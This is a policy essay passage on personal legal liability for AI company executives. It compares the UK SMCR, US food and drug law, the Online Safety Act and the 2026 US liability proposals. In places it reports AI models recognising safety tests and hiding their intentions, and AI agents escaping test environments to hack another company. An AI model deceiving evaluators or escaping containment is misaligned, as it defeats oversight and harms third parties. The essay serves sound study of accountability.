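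Standards of care are clearer for computer security than for model release. Security has established methods for isolating a network or restricting access to valuable files, so an expert could tell a tribunal whether a manager had followed them. Nobody has an equivalent method for deciding whether a powerful model is safe to release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, told a Senate hearing that models increasingly recognise safety tests and may hide their intentions (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). If he is right, a chief executive could see good results on every test and still be badly wrong about whether a model is safe. Named responsibility could therefore work sooner for containment, security and incident reporting than for training and release.

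No regulator can ban someone from the AI industry. American courts can bar people who break certain securities laws from running listed companies, and British courts can disqualify company directors for up to 15 years. The American courts could use this power against an Anthropic executive who misled investors, but not against one who was careless with a test. A bank regulator's ban works because all the banks a person might join need authorisation. Without licensing of AI companies, a banned executive could join a new one that no regulator supervised.

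A government could start by requiring only that each large developer file a responsibility map and keep it up to date, as the EU's voluntary code already encourages. That would at least settle who is in charge before an accident happens, but managers would have little to fear from the map until some penalty depended on it.

### How the SMCR applies to banks' own AI

UK regulators already hold senior managers responsible for AI, but only for its use in financial firms. If a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan, the senior manager in charge of lending answers for the results. In 2022 the Bank of England and the FCA asked whether they should create a separate responsibility for AI. Most respondents thought it unnecessary, because banks use AI in many areas and existing managers already answer for those areas.

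The regulators have kept to that view. *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders*, a guide from the recruitment firm FD Capital, says it is settled that there will be no dedicated AI function. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the regulators have also decided against new AI rules because they think the SMCR and existing rules on outsourcing, resilience and the use of models cover the risks. The FCA has instead promised examples of good and poor practice.

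This is sensible, because with a separate head of AI, the head of lending could deny responsibility for a model that wrongly rejected thousands of borrowers. But it leaves managers unsure how much checking is enough. According to HCR Law's *FCA’s AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026), some people in the industry say it is too burdensome to make managers answer for systems they do not fully understand, while the FCA considers it reasonable to expect managers to understand them.

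Members of Parliament have sided partly with the managers. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how much assurance it expects from senior managers (Mortgage Solutions, 2026). Lawyers also wanted clearer rules (Davidson, 2026, *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers*). The Bank of England and the FCA agreed to act on the committee's criticisms (Computer Weekly, *Finance regulators to address AI risks*). In May the FCA invited firms to say what good practice looks like (Ropes & Gray). The law firm Addleshaw Goddard thinks that, until the guidance comes, managers can learn something from past cases about IT migrations, of which TSB's is the best known.

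By the regulators' reasoning, an AI developer should make the people who run training and approve releases answer for those activities, rather than appoint one head of AI safety to answer for everything. The FCA's expectation that managers understand the system is harder to apply. A bank manager who cannot understand a lending model can go back to a simpler one, but nobody at a frontier developer fully understands the model they are building. Reasonable steps would therefore have to include limiting what a poorly understood model can access.

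### Managers' crimes outside banking

American food and drug law punishes executives without licensing them or requiring a responsibility map. John Park ran Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in an Acme warehouse in Philadelphia in 1970 and in another in Baltimore in 1971. Park relied on his subordinates to deal with the problem, and inspectors found rodents in Baltimore again in 1972. A jury convicted him, and the judge fined him $250.

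The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Park* (1975). Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, it was enough that Park's position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the rodent problem and he had not done so. Prosecutors did not have to prove that he knew about it or meant any harm. An executive can avoid liability by showing that they were powerless to prevent the violation. The Court had taken a similar approach in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), which concerned the head of a drug company that shipped mislabelled products.

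A first offence carries at most a year in prison, and sentences are usually much lighter. But after a large salmonella outbreak in 2010, a court sentenced two executives of an Iowa egg company, Jack and Peter DeCoster, to three months each. They had pleaded guilty to selling contaminated eggs but did not admit that they knew about the contamination.

This doctrine directly addresses executives who avoid finding things out. It would not currently apply to AI intrusions, because hacking generally requires intent, whereas selling contaminated food is an offence whatever the seller intended. Congress would first have to make it an offence to let an agent enter someone else's computer without permission. Slabe points out that the Supreme Court has largely confined crimes that require no proof of fault to regulatory offences with modest penalties, so a long sentence would probably still require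 proof that the executive was at fault.

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 takes a narrower approach. When Ofcom, the communications regulator, demands information from an online company, it can make the company name a senior manager who can ensure that it complies. If the company then withholds the information or knowingly provides false information, the named manager commits a crime unless they took all reasonable steps to prevent this. Executives can also be guilty of a crime if the company disobeys certain Ofcom orders about children's safety through their consent or neglect. Both crimes carry a maximum sentence of two years in prison.

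These offences punish people for hiding information or defying an order, which a court can mostly judge without settled standards for how safe a service should be. That makes the Act a good model for incident reporting at AI developers. But a similar law would do little about a chief executive who told the regulator everything and released a dangerous model before the regulator could order them not to.

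### The proposals of 2026

On 30 September 2026, several US senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI, according to Grande (2026), *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They spoke at a hearing on rogue AI agents chaired by Josh Hawley, a Republican. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next (Krishnan (2026), *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

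The next day Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* sets out its main terms:

- Someone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage would come under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law.
- A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place.
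- Federal and state attorneys general could go to court to stop operators and developers from committing hacking offences.

Murphy and Hawley describe the bill's reach differently. Murphy said it would force the heads of big AI companies to develop responsibly "or face prison time". Hawley wrote of making "the corporations liable" in a newspaper article quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Murphy evidently expects the bill to cover individuals, and the existing hacking law already applies to people as well as companies. But a chief executive does not usually build an agent, so prosecuting one would be easy only if the bill treated managers as developers or made them answer for the company's failure.

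The bill is not close to becoming law. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported that the senators had formally introduced it, but LaCasse reported a day later that they had announced plans to. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), which opposes the bill, gave it little chance so late in this Congress. Reuters reported that other senators have been negotiating a duty of care for AI companies that may also stop states from enforcing some of their own AI laws.

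Leopold argues that prosecutors should test the existing hacking law against AI companies now, and that Congress should amend it if those prosecutions fail. He wants to prevent the people who run these companies from escaping responsibility by delegating a crime to a machine. He suspects that one serious prosecution would change the industry very quickly.

The investor Giorgos Tsetis wants a narrower rule in *no one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (Tsetis, 2026). He calls for consequences for leaders who release systems they know pose serious risks, underfund safety teams or ignore their warnings, or hide problems. He leaves open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal.

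Tsetis co-founded Nutrafol, which sells hair-growth supplements, and says that being legally responsible for their safety made him look for dangers that were not on any checklist. This is weak evidence about AI, because it is one executive's memory of selling a much less dangerous product. But he has invested in Anthropic and xAI, so he is arguing for a rule that might cost him money. His claim that AI leaders risk nothing personally goes too far, because founders could lose fortunes in shares.

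Slabe proposes a crime that only a company could commit. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the company had developed and deployed it, even if only internally. The company would escape conviction if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. He modelled the proposal on the UK offence of failing to prevent fraud. Slabe has also supported punishing individuals in another field, having led the introduction of Australian workplace manslaughter offences that can send officers to prison for up to 25 years.

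Other proposals also focus on companies. The AI LEAD Act of 2025 would let people sue developers over defective AI products (FedScoop, *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits*). Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The GUARD Act would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexual conduct with children or encourage them to harm themselves. It passed the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously in April (Senator Hawley's office, 2026, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*).

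The wording of the Future of Life Institute's model bills may make individual managers liable, though the bills appear to cover only companies. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would make a frontier developer pay for any catastrophe its model caused, however careful the developer had been. A catastrophe means at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, over $1 billion of property damage in a year, or major disruption to critical infrastructure. Both this bill and the institute's product liability bill define "developer" to include any person who controls a developer through "day-to-day managerial authority" over training, testing or release. The product liability bill expressly counts individuals as persons.

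A chief executive who personally approves training runs might fit that definition. But a court might decide that it covers only parent and sister companies, because lawyers often use similar wording for corporate groups. If it covers executives, the catastrophe bill would be harsher on them than any other proposal here, since taking every reasonable step would be no defence. The bill would also give them a reason to stay out of safety decisions, because it exempts board members without day-to-day authority. The SMCR discourages this by keeping managers responsible for work they delegate.

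| Proposal | Status | Kind of liability | Does it reach individuals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced October 2026, not law | Civil and criminal | Murphy says so, but Hawley refers to corporations |
| Leopold's call for prosecutions | Opinion article | Criminal | Yes, company officers |
| Tsetis's proposal | Opinion article | Left open | Yes, for knowing risks and concealment |
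| Slabe's failure-to-prevent offence | Policy proposal | Criminal | No |
| Future of Life Institute bills | Models for state legislatures | Civil | Possibly, if they manage development day to day |
| AI LEAD Act, CLAIM Act | Bills in Congress, not law | Civil | Aimed at developers |
| GUARD Act | Passed a Senate committee | Criminal | Aimed at companies |

Florida is trying to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally responsible. Its attorney general has sued both him and the company under consumer protection law, according to Dickinson Wright. The state wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party, and from advertising ChatGPT as safe. These orders would affect OpenAI's business more than Altman's own finances.

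### Proving fault when nobody intended the harm

The hacking law requires intent, but no employee told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, and software cannot legally have a guilty mind. Keith reported that speakers at a congressional panel in October warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent broke the law. They were right, and Leopold's test case would probably fail for lack of intent unless prosecutors found an executive who knew what the agents were doing and let them continue.

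The law professor Mihailis Diamantis would treat an AI system like an employee, making the company responsible for what its AI did. As Slabe explains, a court could then infer the company's state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct. This would help convict the company but would not help convict the person who ran it.

The bill from Hawley and Murphy is more practical. Prosecutors would have to show only that the developer knew or should have known the agent was capable of hacking and did not put reasonable safeguards in place, not that anyone expected a particular attack. Developers test their models for hacking ability, so the company's own reports would often prove that it knew. Skipping the test would be a poor defence, because a developer with a powerful coding model has reason to know what it might do.

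Suppose a manager knows that a test environment has an open internet connection and runs the test anyway. If the agents attack another company, a jury could fairly call the manager reckless. If the manager had independent engineers check the environment and the agents found a flaw nobody knew about, the manager should not be guilty. The hardest case is a manager who never asked whether the environment was secure. That person lacks the knowledge Tsetis would require, but could be guilty under the "had reason to know" standard or the doctrine from *Park*.

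Tsetis's test is too broad. AI leaders say publicly that their technology could be catastrophic, so almost any of them who released a model could be said to have knowingly taken a serious risk, and the more honest ones would be the easiest to convict. A fairer rule would require that the leader knew about a specific danger, such as one the testing team had warned about, and did not deal with it. This would work best for repeated failures, because a company that has disclosed one escape can hardly call the next one unforeseeable. It would do less about a new kind of failure, which could also be the most harmful.

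Civil liability can extend further than criminal liability because it is not a punishment. According to Common Dreams, California's AB 316 already bars defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI acted autonomously, though they can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable.

RedState objects that holding developers liable is like blaming a carmaker when robbers use one of its cars to get away. The objection is reasonable when a human criminal misuses a model, but it does not fit the attack on Hugging Face, where no outside criminal was involved and the developer itself was running the agents.

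### Scapegoats and hidden results

If an accident could send someone to prison, a company would have a strong reason to make sure that person was not the chief executive. It could name a head of safety, give them too little money or authority to do the job, and blame them later. This is plausible, since regulators appear to have fined only one executive at TSB.

A map filed before the accident makes this harder, particularly if the chief executive has to keep responsibility for releases. Allowing managers to argue in their defence that they were powerless would help too. A head of testing who had asked for two more weeks and been refused in writing could produce the refusal in court, and prosecutors could turn to whoever wrote it. But managers would write many more defensive memos, as some bankers have under the SMCR. A person with real authority can also refuse a request without writing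 anything down.

Personal penalties could also make managers hide bad test results. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would make developers keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years, and let a court infer that any records they could not produce were unfavourable. Slabe's offence has a similar effect, because a company without records would struggle to prove that it had taken precautions. Both ideas suit companies better than individuals, because prosecutors in a criminal trial normally have to prove an individual's guilt. The UK abandoned a reversed burden of proof for bankers even though the penalty was only a fine or a ban.

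Personal criminal liability could also make incidents harder to investigate in the US, where individuals can refuse to give evidence against themselves but companies cannot. An engineer who fears prison may say nothing until a lawyer arrives, but might explain freely how the agents escaped if only the company faced charges. For a new technology, that explanation could be more valuable than a conviction. The Online Safety Act reduces this problem because managers who report honestly avoid its information offences. A law could go further and bar prosecutors from using a prompt incident report against the person who filed it, unless that person acted recklessly or lied.

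### Departures and relocation

Careful people may be the first to refuse a job that could send them to prison. If they did, AI developers would end up with leaders who worry less about prison and about accidents. The SMCR is a poor guide to how many would refuse, because its penalties are mild. Food and drug companies still find executives despite the *Park* doctrine, though courts rarely imprison anyone under it.

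How many people would leave probably depends on the defence the law allows. Under a strict rule like the one in the catastrophe bill, a careful leader could lose everything through bad luck and might well resign. A reasonable-steps rule would give careful leaders much less to fear than reckless ones, and could even strengthen their position inside the company. A head of testing who can say "I could go to prison for this" has a better argument for delay than one who can only appeal to a colleague's conscience.

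Founders are less likely to leave than salaried managers, because running the company is part of what they value. The greatest shortage might be among mid-level security and testing managers, who would be named on the responsibility map but own far less of the company than founders do. Developers could pay them more, but paying them in shares would also reward them for approving a risky release.

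Opponents of liability most often cite competition with China. At the September hearing, the Republican senator Joni Ernst said the US must not fall behind, and RedState predicted a chilling effect on American developers. American law cannot easily reach Chinese executives, so a rule that made American companies much slower would help their Chinese competitors. But sealing a test environment properly might take days, while holding back a finished model could mean a delay of months, so the objection is much stronger against liability for releases than against liability for careless containment.

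Moving a company's legal home to a state such as Nevada would do little to protect an executive from liability, because federal criminal law covers the whole country and states can apply their product liability laws to harm within their borders. The Future of Life Institute's bills would apply if a state's residents suffered harm or if people in the state could use the model.

Moving abroad would work better, although a frontier developer would have to move or replace thousands of specialists and a great deal of computing equipment. Regulators already struggle to enforce rules on online services based in other countries. In October 2025 Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring a request for information, and 4chan, which had already sued Ofcom in an American court, refused to pay. The UK would face the same problem if it tried to punish the head of an American AI developer.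 It could restrict the company's business in Britain, but it could imprison the executive only if they travelled there or the US extradited them. For the five developers discussed here, which all do most of their business in the US, personal liability depends mainly on what Congress and the American courts decide.
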